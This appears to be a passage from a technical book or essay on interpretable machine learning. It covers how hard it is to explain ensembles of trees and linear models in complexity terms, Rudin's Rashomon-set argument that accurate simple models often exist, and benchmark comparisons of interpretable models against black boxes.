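A doctor can read each of the three trees in the neck injury model, but has to consider all three at once to find out which signs were enough to flag a particular child. Computational interpretability measures how difficult such questions are to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* as a way to compare types of model. For a given question, one type is more interpretable than another if it takes fundamentally less computation to answer. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes an absolute version, in which a model counts as interpretable if an algorithm can compute explanations of it efficiently.

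"Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. An algorithm whose running time doubles with every added feature is not efficient in this sense.

### Five questions about a prediction

A small ensemble might have three trees with one split each. One tree votes "high risk" if the patient is over 60, another if the patient takes drug A, and the third if the patient takes drug B. The prediction is the majority vote. A patient who is over 60 and takes drug A but not drug B gets two "high risk" votes out of three, so the prediction is high risk.

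| Question | What it means | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | Do these features guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are? | Age alone: no. Age and drug A: yes |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | What is the fewest features that guarantee it? | Two: age and drug A |
| What is the smallest change? | How few features have to change to flip the prediction? | One: age or drug A |
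| What is the share of completions? | With some features fixed, what share of the possible records get the same prediction? | With age fixed: 3 of 4, or 75% |
| What are the Shapley values? | How much does each feature contribute to the prediction? | Age +1/3, drug A +1/3, drug B −1/6 |

Shapley values come from revealing the patient's features one at a time. Half of the eight possible records are high risk, so the chance of a high-risk prediction starts at 50%. Learning that the patient is over 60 raises it to 75%, and learning about drug A then raises it to 100%. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all six orders. The three values add up to 1/2, the difference between 50% and 100%. The calculation treats the features as independent, as most research on this topic does.

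With three yes/no features, a computer can answer all five questions by listing the eight possible records. Fifty such features give about 10¹⁵ possible records, so the computer needs a faster method.

For a single decision tree, a program can answer four of the questions quickly. To find the share of completions, for instance, it goes through the leaves and adds up the shares of records that reach each one. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which Barceló and colleagues prove is hard even for one tree. A patient's whole record is always a sufficient reason, and a program can drop features one at a time as long as the rest still guarantee the prediction, but the reason it ends up with may not be the smallest. Suppose the rule is "high risk if over 60, or if taking both drugs", and the patient meets both conditions. If the program drops age first, it can't drop either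 drug afterwards, although age alone would have been enough.

For a single linear model, by contrast, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. A program can rank the features by how much they support the prediction, then add them in that order until the remaining features can't overturn it. The exact share of completions is hard to compute, though a program can approximate it efficiently. So neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable on every question.

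### Many small models are hard to explain

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied the same questions for ensembles whose members vote, with equal or unequal weights. When there is no limit on the number of members, all five questions are hard, both for trees and for linear models. They are hard in different ways:

- **Smallest change: NP-complete.** Anyone can check a proposed change quickly by running the model on the altered record, but no known algorithm finds the smallest one efficiently in every case. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve all of them, and most researchers doubt that one exists.
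- **Checking a sufficient reason: coNP-complete.** This is the mirror image. A single counterexample refutes a proposed reason, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no counterexample exists.
- **Smallest sufficient reason: Σ₂ᵖ-complete.** This problem has one search inside another. For each set of features it considers, a program has to search for counterexamples.
- **Share of completions and Shapley values: #P-hard.** These require counting how many records meet a condition, which is generally harder than finding one.

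Making the members smaller doesn't help. Suppose a town wants a camera on at least one end of every street, and each feature records whether a particular junction has a camera. Each street has a tree with two splits that votes yes if either end has a camera. The ensemble also has trees that always vote no, one fewer than there are streets, so the majority is yes only if every street has a camera. If the town has no cameras yet, the smallest change that flips the output to yes is to put cameras at the smallest set of junctions that covers every street. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, even though each tree has at most three leaves and is easy to read. Bassan and colleagues show that all five questions stay hard when every member of the ensemble is below some small fixed size.

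Limiting the number of members affects ensembles of trees very differently from ensembles of linear models. In the table, "easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Question | One tree | Fixed number of trees | One linear model | Two linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Easy | Hard |
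| Share of completions | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |

### Why a few trees are manageable

Every record ends up at exactly one leaf of each tree, so a program can go through every combination of one leaf per tree instead of every possible record. It discards contradictory combinations, such as a leaf for patients over 60 with a leaf for patients under 50, and works out the vote for each of the rest.

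This list answers four of the questions. A proposed reason is sufficient if every combination compatible with it gives the same prediction. To find the smallest change, the program counts how many of the patient's features would have to change to fit each combination that gives the opposite prediction, and takes the lowest count. Each combination covers a known share of records, so adding these shares gives the share of completions, and similar sums give the Shapley values.

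An ensemble of $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each has at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves. Three trees with eight leaves each give at most 8³ = 512 combinations, but a hundred give up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to list.

The method works as well for tree sums, which add leaf values instead of votes, because each combination of leaves has a single total. The neck injury model has at most 16 splits, so at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, however the splits are divided among the trees. A laptop can go through them in moments.

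The number of trees still matters a great deal because it is the exponent in the running time. Doubling the number of leaves per tree multiplies the work by eight for three trees and by 1,024 for ten. This is probably unavoidable in general, because checking a sufficient reason for $k$ trees is essentially the same problem as finding a clique, a group of people in a social network who all know each other. Each leaf corresponds to a person, and two leaves from different trees correspond to people who know each other if one record can reach both. The clique problem is in a class called W[1], and researchers believe that every algorithm for problems this hard has a running time whose exponent grows with the size of the group.

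Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that the growing exponent disappears if both the number and size of the trees are limited. Limiting only the number of leaves of the rarer kind is enough to limit size, so a tree with thousands of low-risk leaves and three high-risk ones still counts as small.

With both limits in place, finding the smallest sufficient reason also becomes tractable. Three eight-leaf trees have 21 splits in total, so they use at most 21 features. A program can test all 2²¹ (about two million) sets of features against the 512 combinations of leaves, which takes about a billion simple checks.

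When the trees are large, finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, but the list of combinations turns it into a more familiar problem. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction. In the example with three one-split trees, changing either the patient's age or drug A alone flips the prediction, so the reason must include both. Finding the fewest features that cover every such set is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues suggest using a SAT solver, a general program for logic problems that is often fast in practice.

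### Why two linear models can be hard

Suppose each feature records whether a shopping basket contains a particular item. In an ensemble of two linear models, one votes yes if the basket costs less than £100, and the other votes yes if it costs more. Bassan and colleagues count a tie as a yes, so the ensemble outputs no only if the basket costs exactly £100.

An empty basket gives a yes. To find out whether any basket gives a no, a program has to determine whether some set of items adds up to exactly £100. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and the proof for two linear models uses this fact. The proof works however ties are treated. If a yes required both votes, one model could vote yes on totals of at most £100 and the other on totals of at least £100, and the ensemble would output yes only at exactly £100.

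Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction is hard for a similar reason. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard, because it includes finding out whether the prediction ever changes. Bassan and colleagues prove that this second problem reaches the higher level of difficulty, where one search is nested inside another, but their proof needs five linear models.

However, the problem is hard only when prices have so many digits that nearly every basket has a different total. If prices are in whole pence, there are only 10,001 possible totals from zero to £100, so a program can add one item at a time and keep a list of the totals it can reach.

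Fitted regression coefficients often have that many digits, but the integer risk scores described earlier don't. Two scorecards might each have 50 yes/no items worth between −5 and 5 points. Each total then lies between −250 and 250, so there are at most 501² = 251,001 pairs of totals, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible records. A program can therefore easily check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change when two such scorecards vote, although these tasks are hard in the worst case for two voting linear models.

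### Ensembles that collapse into one model

The way an ensemble combines its members also matters. In the definitions that Bassan and colleagues use, each linear model compares its score with a threshold and passes on only a yes or a no. If the ensemble instead adds the scores and applies one threshold at the end, the members merge:

$$(w_1 \cdot x + b_1) + (w_2 \cdot x + b_2) = (w_1 + w_2) \cdot x + (b_1 + b_2)$$

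An average of linear regressions is itself a linear regression, whether the ensemble has two members or two thousand. So although Bassan and colleagues suggest that many of their findings extend to regression, their finding that an ensemble of two linear models is hard to explain can't extend to such an average.

Averaging the probabilities from two logistic regressions is an intermediate case. If the cut-off is 50%, the average reaches it exactly when the two log odds add up to zero or more, so the pair is again equivalent to one linear model. This equivalence generally doesn't hold if the cut-off is 25%.

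Trees that each use only one feature can also be merged into a simpler model, even when they vote. The three one-split trees from the start of this section are equivalent to a scorecard with one point for each item and a threshold of two. An explainable boosting machine merges thousands of trees in the same way, since all the trees that use age, for example, add up to one curve.

The curves make several of the questions easy to answer. Suppose a patient's score is 2.0 above the cut-off. Changing a feature to its most favourable value would lower the score by 1.5 for age, 1.0 for blood pressure and 0.3 for temperature. No single change is enough to flip the prediction, but changing both age and blood pressure is. Age alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction, because the other two features together can lower the score by only 1.3.

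*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) confirms that a program can efficiently check a sufficient reason, find the smallest one and find the smallest change that alters the prediction, provided the additive model has one curve per feature and each feature has a fixed set of values. When features can take arbitrary values, the paper lists additive models built from boosted trees as a hard case. That difficulty doesn't arise for a boosting machine that stores each curve as a table of bands, since finding the lowest entry in a table is easy.

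Some questions remain difficult even with a curve for every feature. A reader can see from the plot that a feature moves the score, but finding out whether it ever changes a yes-or-no prediction is coNP-complete. A small effect changes the prediction only if the other features can bring the score close enough to the cut-off, and checking this is much like asking whether some selection of items in a shop costs exactly £100. Shapley values are easy to compute for the score, because each one is the height of the feature's curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. Computing them exactly for the yes-or-no prediction is #P-complete, although it becomes manageable if the model's weights are small whole numbers.

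Two features per tree are enough to prevent this kind of collapse, as in the camera example, where finding the smallest change is already NP-complete.

An ensemble can also reduce to a simpler model when it uses few features. A random forest that uses only five yes/no features has 32 possible inputs, so a table of 32 predictions can replace it, however many trees it contains.

Collapsing an ensemble into a single model helps only if that model is easy to explain. An ensemble of neural networks is equivalent to one larger neural network, and Barceló and colleagues show that the first four questions are hard even for a single network. Bassan and colleagues list computing Shapley values as hard for a single network too.

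Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who want computable explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. That is reasonable for trees that mix features, but a boosting machine with thousands of one-feature trees is an exception. The number of parts is a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to explain unless one also knows which features each part uses and how the ensemble combines their outputs.

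### Computing cost and human understanding

An obvious objection is that a computer's workload is a poor guide to what a person can understand. A decision tree with a million leaves does well on four of the five questions, but nobody could understand it. Three trees with a thousand leaves each have at most a billion combinations, which is manageable for a computer but far too many for a reader. A sufficient reason may be easy to compute and still list 600 features.

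The measure can also overstate how hard a model is to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues show that a single rule list can be harder to explain than a single decision tree. When lines may combine several conditions, it is computationally hard to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. A decision tree with one test per split may need to be far larger than the list it represents. But the seven-line stroke list from the first section is one of the most readable models in this field. It uses five yes/no conditions and three age bands, so there are only 2⁵ × 3 = 96 kinds of patient to check. Hardness results describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they don't show that a list this short is hard to explain.

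These results also describe the worst case, and a particular forest of 100 trees may be much easier to explain than the count of 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations suggests. Bassan and colleagues cite several methods that translate tree ensembles into logic or optimization problems and use solvers to explain their predictions.

Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They present their results as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable, and they don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. Studies with readers are needed to find out whether people understand a model.

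If a bank uses three small trees, an efficient algorithm can find the smallest change that would have reversed a rejected applicant's decision and guarantee that no smaller change would have worked. If the bank uses a forest of 100 trees, a solver may also find the smallest change, but the bank can't know in advance how long that will take. An approximate method may give the applicant a wrong answer.

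## Why an accurate simple model may exist

A bank can quickly explain a decision made by three small trees, but it will use them only if they predict well enough. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests and co-developed CART, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accuracy generally requires complex methods. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

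### Breiman, Hoadley and Rudin

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The grades rested partly on a comparison over ten datasets, in which the forest made fewer errors than the tree on every dataset. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Forest error | CART tree error |
|---|---|---|
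| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed in a comment on Breiman's paper. Hoadley had built a scorecard that was an additive model with step-shaped curves. It used 27 of 36 available characteristics and had 162 weights. A typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics, so Hoadley called it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and adding interactions didn't improve it. It also beat the usual smaller scorecard on four test samples, three of them taken one, two and three years later. On these data, leaving out interactions didn't reduce accuracy, but using fewer characteristics did. Hoadley did not claim that the result would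 hold for every dataset.

Breiman replied that the Fair, Isaac method was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it is the norm, at least for noisy tabular data. In Rudin's view, Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the only simple models he compared were linear models and CART trees. Additive models are also readable and can fit much more than linear models can. CART's B for prediction applies to one greedy algorithm, not to decision trees in general. The stroke data support this, because most of the gap between CART and the forest came from CART's search.

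One of Breiman's own examples also fits Rudin's reading. On records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features, a forest had an error of 12.3% and logistic regression 17.4%. A forest that used only one feature had an error of 14.3%. Such a forest is equivalent to a single readable, step-shaped curve, yet it closes about 60% of the gap between logistic regression and the full forest. The remaining two percentage points amount to about three patients. The curve's error may be somewhat understated, because Breiman picked the feature after analysing all the patients.

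### The argument from many good models

Rudin argues against the dilemma using another of Breiman's ideas, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman took this as a warning against trusting any one of them as an explanation of nature. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that if many models are good, some of them are probably simple.

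Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a training loss $\hat{L}$ and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(g) + \theta \}$$

If the best tree in a class misclassifies 28% of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class with an error of 29% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class. If 2,000 out of 100,000 trees qualify, the ratio is 2%. For models with continuous coefficients, the ratio is calculated from volumes instead of counts.

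The argument then runs as follows:

1. Outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical features can have different outcomes.
2. Noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts move to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models is near-optimal.
3. Simple functions can closely approximate complex ones.
4. A large Rashomon set of complex models therefore contains simple ones too.

### What noise does

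Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, and someone then flips a random share ρ of the yes-or-no outcomes. Its expected error becomes

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

If 20% of outcomes are flipped, two models with error rates of 10% and 13% will have error rates of 26% and 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so if the Rashomon set includes every model within two points of the best, the worse model now belongs to it.

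Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. A measured accuracy of $a$ on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. On 1,000 cases, that is 0.9 points for an accuracy of 90% and 1.4 points for an accuracy of 70%. A measured 70% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 73%, and a one-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

This helps explain why so many algorithms seem to tie on noisy data. It doesn't show that they are equally good, because with 100,000 cases the standard error would be 0.14 points, small enough to reveal a one-point difference. It also isn't evidence for the theorem behind step 4, which uses a margin that the analyst chooses and would apply equally if every loss were known exactly. A tie between two black boxes also doesn't provide a readable model.

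In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) work out how noise might lead an analyst to choose simpler models. They prove that flipping outcomes at random increases the variance of a model's loss, and that a bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with this variance. An analyst who sees the gap in cross-validation will choose a simpler class of models. In a simulation on four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees as the noise increased.

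The simpler class then has a higher Rashomon ratio. On 14 datasets, the ratio fell as the maximum tree depth rose from one to seven. This happens because an extra level turns each bad tree into a vast number of deeper trees, nearly all of them also bad. The proof assumes that every leaf of a near-optimal tree has a clear majority outcome and that some features are of little use.

The ratio compares models only with the best in their own class, however, so a high ratio does not guarantee high accuracy. A class whose only member predicts that nobody will have a stroke has a ratio of 100%. Any evidence of accuracy has to come from the cross-validation step, which shows that a simpler class does better than a complex one that overfits. But an analyst can also reduce overfitting with a model that is still unreadable, such as a random forest, which averages hundreds of trees.

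In a more direct test, Semenova and colleagues kept the model class the same and added noise by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets. They then listed all the near-optimal trees of depth four. On average, the number of such trees rose with the noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

Noise doesn't make the underlying pattern simpler. Suppose an outcome occurs only in patients who take exactly one of two drugs (an exclusive-or), and the four combinations of taking or not taking each drug are equally common. A tree with four leaves classifies every patient correctly, while an additive model with a cut-off can get at most three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%. If 20% of the outcomes flip at random, the tree's accuracy falls to 80% and the additive model's to 65%. The gap narrows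 from 25 percentage points to 15, but the tree is still clearly more accurate.

### An exact result for ridge regression

In ridge regression, the link between noise and the Rashomon ratio can be worked out exactly. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty of $C$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding random noise of variance λ to every feature has the same average effect as raising $C$ by λ, because larger coefficients amplify the noise and so increase the error.

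With one feature, whose average square is $s^2$, moving the coefficient a distance $d$ from its best value raises the loss by $(s^2 + C)d^2$. Near-optimal coefficients therefore lie within $\sqrt{\theta/(s^2+C)}$ of the best one. Semenova and colleagues leave out of the class any coefficient whose penalty alone would exceed a maximum loss $L_{\max}$, so the class extends $\sqrt{L_{\max}/C}$ on either side of zero. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

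$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta}{L_{\max}} \cdot \frac{C}{s^2 + C}}$$

The ratio rises with $C$, so it also rises with noise. If $s^2$ and $L_{\max}$ are both 1 and θ is 0.01, increasing $C$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the ratio from 3.0% to 5.8%.

But the Rashomon set itself gets smaller. The range of near-optimal coefficients narrows from 0.19 to 0.16, and the ratio rises only because the range of permitted coefficients shrinks much more, from 6.3 to 2.8. The next step of the argument depends on the set being large, not just on it being a large share of the permitted coefficients. This result also concerns noise in the features, whereas the rest of the argument concerns noise in the outcomes.

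### The packing argument

The step from many good models to simple ones is geometric. Take the distance between two models to be the average difference between their predictions. Semenova and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, make two assumptions:

- **Approximation.** Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ.
- **Smoothness.** Models with similar predictions have similar losses. If two models are a distance δ apart, their losses differ by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$.

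The Rashomon set is a region in the space of models. Suppose $B$ balls of radius δ fit inside it without overlapping. By the approximation assumption, each ball contains a simple model that approximates the model at its centre. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least $B$ different simple models.

The argument relies heavily on the approximation assumption, because if a simple model is close enough to the best complex model, it must also be accurate. Suppose the loss is the average absolute difference between predicted risk and outcome, which makes $K$ equal to 1. If a simple model's predictions differ from those of the best complex model by 0.02 on average, its loss can be at most 0.02 higher, so it belongs to a Rashomon set with a margin of 0.03. This reasoning uses a single ball around the best model and does not depend on the size of the Rashomon set.

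A large Rashomon set still helps because it provides more simple models to choose from. If it is wide enough to hold balls of radius 0.05, a cruder approximation is enough. But a set of many good models scattered among bad ones can be large without being wide, and then the argument fails.

### Can simple models approximate complex ones?

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend the approximation assumption in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They point out that decision trees can approximate practically any function, that shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree.

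These facts don't guarantee a small tree. As the section on tree sums showed, five trees with 15 splits in total can be equivalent to a single tree with 1,024 leaves. Semenova and colleagues collect several approximation results, including one for smooth functions of $d$ features. If a model divides the space into $N$ fixed pieces and predicts a constant in each, its error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. With ten features, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many pieces, compared with twice as many for one feature.

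Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a shallow tree can stand in for a more complex classifier. Suppose a patient is healthy if two blood measurements, plotted against each other, fall inside a circle. There are three possibilities:

- **No tree works.** If the tree can split on only one of the measurements, it can't separate patients who differ only in the other.
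- **A tree works, but no depth is always enough.** If each split can be any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle as closely as desired. But the more the patients cluster around the edge of the circle, the more splits it needs.
- **A fixed depth is enough.** If no patients fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle, a polygon can pass through the ring and separate the groups perfectly. A ring one tenth as wide as the circle's radius has room for an eight-sided polygon, so eight splits are enough. A ring one hundredth as wide needs 23.

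Bressan and colleagues prove that every case falls into one of these three groups, provided the permitted splits have a finite VC dimension. In the third group, the same tree depth is enough for every population of patients and every level of accuracy. But that depth depends on the classifier and the permitted splits, and it may be far too large for a person to follow the tree.

Whether simple models can approximate complex ones depends on the function that the data require. The best reply to the objection is that ordinary tabular data often require only a simple function. On a FICO dataset of loan applicants, Rudin and colleagues report that a decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, the same as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. This result covers only one dataset and does not follow from the theorem. Semenova and colleagues call their conditions plausible but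 mostly hard to verify.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime within two years. No model can predict this perfectly, because it depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, like finding a job. Image recognition isn't noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Language also counts as non-noisy, and very large neural networks dominate both fields.

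Rudin came to this distinction through a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The logistic regression model was also simple enough for power engineers to comment on, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data.

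Breiman's table partly fits the distinction. On letter and digit recognition, which have little noise, the forest made roughly two thirds to three quarters fewer errors than the single tree. On the diabetes data, it made about 4% fewer. The glass data fit less well, because the forest has a large lead even though the error is high. But that dataset has only 214 samples of six types of glass, so the high error may reflect a shortage of data rather than noise.

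When a problem has no noise, the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect an accurate simple model, but one may still exist. For example, the outcome of a finished tic-tac-toe game involves no chance, and a short rule list predicts it perfectly.

### Existing, being findable and being readable

If an accurate simple model exists, an analyst gains a good deal from searching only the simple class. At most 291,840 classifiers use three or fewer of 20 yes/no features, as calculated in the section on sparsity. Suppose at least one of them has a true error within one point of the best possible classifier's. By a theorem of Semenova and colleagues, with 10,000 patients there is a 95% probability that the lowest training error among these small classifiers is at most 2.2 points above the best possible classifier's true error and at most 2.9 points below it. The hospital can therefore learn roughly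 how accurate any classifier could be without having to train a complex one.

Nobody can check the supposition, because it concerns true errors, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The sign can mislead when the algorithms share a weakness. For instance, greedy trees, random forests and boosted trees may all miss the same exclusive-or, and so tie with each other and with a linear model.

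On all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues examined, enlarging the model class at first lowered the best training error while the Rashomon ratio held steady or rose. Beyond a certain size, the error barely changed and the ratio fell. That size was often a good choice for the model class.

An accurate simple model may exist but be hard to find, because searching for the best sparse tree or scorecard is NP-hard. The algorithms described in the section on sparsity can now do this for many small models. Rudin and colleagues describe software that lists every near-optimal sparse tree for a dataset, so users can choose the one that best fits their knowledge. These trees are near-optimal only among sparse trees, so users still need to compare them with a black box on test data.

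The theorems also don't guarantee that a "simple" model is readable, because "simple" refers to any smaller class that approximates a larger one. Trees with 500 leaves are simpler than trees with 5,000, but both are too large for a doctor to read.

### When a restriction improves accuracy

The Rashomon argument is about whether the best simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one. An analyst also has to estimate the model from limited data, which can favour the simple class. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, restricting the class improves accuracy when it lowers the estimation error (the excess error from learning from a finite sample) by more than it raises the approximation error (the lowest error possible in the class).

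In linear regression, for example, fitting $p$ coefficients by least squares to $n$ cases adds roughly $p/n$ times the noise variance to the squared error. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the best model with five features chosen in advance has a squared error 0.05 higher than the best model with all 100. The table shows how far each fitted model's error would exceed the unavoidable noise.

| Training cases | All 100 features | Five features |
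|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 1,900 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |

The small model is clearly better with 500 cases but clearly worse with 10,000, where more data won't help it much because nearly all of its remaining error comes from the missing features. Doubling the noise variance raises the number of cases at which the two models perform equally well from 1,900 to 3,800. Noise therefore extends the range of sample sizes in which simple models perform better, but the larger model is still better with enough data.

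Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a problem has little noise, restricting the class of models can make both parts of the error worse. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ measures the capacity of the class, such as its VC dimension, and $n$ is the number of training cases. If the class contains a model that makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to $V/n$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 training cases, a large class with a capacity of 100 that contains such a model would have an estimation error of about 0.01, while a small class with a capacity of 10 that lacks one would have an error of about 0.03. The large class's advantage in this example fits the success of large models at recognizing images.

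### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas and colleagues measure how much restricting a model increases its error on a particular dataset. One example predicts the average test scores of Californian schools from ten features, with the scores scaled to have a variance of 1. A linear model that uses only the share of pupils with subsidized lunches has a mean squared error of 0.122. Adding average income, the share of English learners and spending per pupil lowers it to 0.097. The best linear model with all ten features reaches 0.095, so the other six features together reduce the error by only 0.002. These figures measure fit to the data rather than accuracy on new schools, and they compare the smaller models with a full linear model, not with a black box.

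How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up also depends on what the reader needs. Bertsimas and colleagues consider explaining a model in steps, each of which sets or changes one coefficient. In the child's-age example from the first section, the most accurate first step sets the height coefficient to about 1.27. If the second step can only add a weight coefficient, the lowest possible error is then 0.39. A less accurate first step, with a height coefficient of 2.12, allows the second step to reduce the error to 0.25.

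## Measured differences in accuracy on tabular data

Researchers can't work out from theory how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on a particular tabular dataset, so they have to train both an interpretable model and a black box and compare them. The measured difference depends a good deal on how they train and compare the models.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires tuning both the interpretable model and the black box, which means searching for good settings such as the learning rate or the depth of the trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that rates models with Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A model gains points by beating other models on individual datasets, and a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. In an early version of the leaderboard, which Lennart Purucker posted in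 *New LBs*, the explainable boosting machine and LightGBM, a popular algorithm for boosted trees, both had 1,202 points with default settings. After tuning, and after averaging models with different good settings, the explainable boosting machine had 1,292 points and LightGBM 1,526. At those ratings LightGBM should win about four times out of five, an advantage that a comparison with default settings would have missed.

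Poor settings can also hurt an interpretable model. The study that introduced IGANN, an additive model that fits its curves with small neural networks, found that it could beat the boosting machine. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds the opposite and attributes the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not let the boosting machine use any feature pairs.

Results also depend on the choice of datasets. FIGS, for example, did very well on one set of benchmarks and worse than an ordinary tree on another. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. Those they removed included duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and datasets that leaked the answer. They tested most models with the default settings and 200 random ones, and repeated each test on 9 or 30 splits of each dataset.

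A tie in a small test is not evidence of equal accuracy. Suppose an interpretable model's AUC is 0.02 lower than a black box's, and the range of uncertainty runs from 0.05 lower to 0.01 higher. The difference isn't significant, but the interpretable model's AUC could still be 0.05 lower. To show that a model is no worse in practice, researchers have to decide before seeing the results how large a loss they would accept, then check that the range of uncertainty excludes anything larger.

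Reports of average accuracy should include the results for each dataset. An interpretable model that matches a black box on nine datasets and loses 20 points of accuracy on the tenth has the same average loss as one that loses two points on every dataset. The first model would be a safe choice for most problems but a terrible one for the tenth.

### Two early contests

Much of the early evidence for interpretable models came from single problems. The best known concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has more than 130 items, and the company keeps its formula secret. Rudin and several colleagues trained a rule list on public records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

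- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS were each right about roughly two thirds of the defendants.

This is good evidence that Broward County didn't need COMPAS to get that accuracy, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because the algorithm fitted the rule list to the county's own records, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere. A black box trained on the same records might have beaten both.

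The 2018 FICO contest allowed a fairer comparison. The company released data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes, and asked entrants to train a black box and explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead. It sorted the features into ten groups, calculated a small additive score for each group, and combined the ten scores into one estimate of risk. The team reported that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes they could train on the same data. The seven-leaf tree from the previous section also matched the accuracy of black boxes on FICO data. However, loan repayment is a noisy outcome, so Rudin would expect interpretable models and black boxes to be about equally accurate here.

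According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed in the 2000s that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The difference in error rates can still be large, depending on the starting point. If always guessing the most common outcome is wrong 50% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong 14% of the time, which is 40% more errors than the complex model makes.

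### Interpretable methods against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses far more datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for binary classification. It tests nine interpretable methods on regression and seven on classification, for a total of 12 different methods because some are used for both. Each method had up to 50 trials to find good settings, within limits that kept the models fairly small. For example, trees could have at most six levels.

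In regression, there was a clear order:

1. The explainable boosting machine ranked first.
2. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, together with IGANN and a polynomial regression. The polynomial regression adds squares and products of the features, then uses an L1 penalty to remove most of them.
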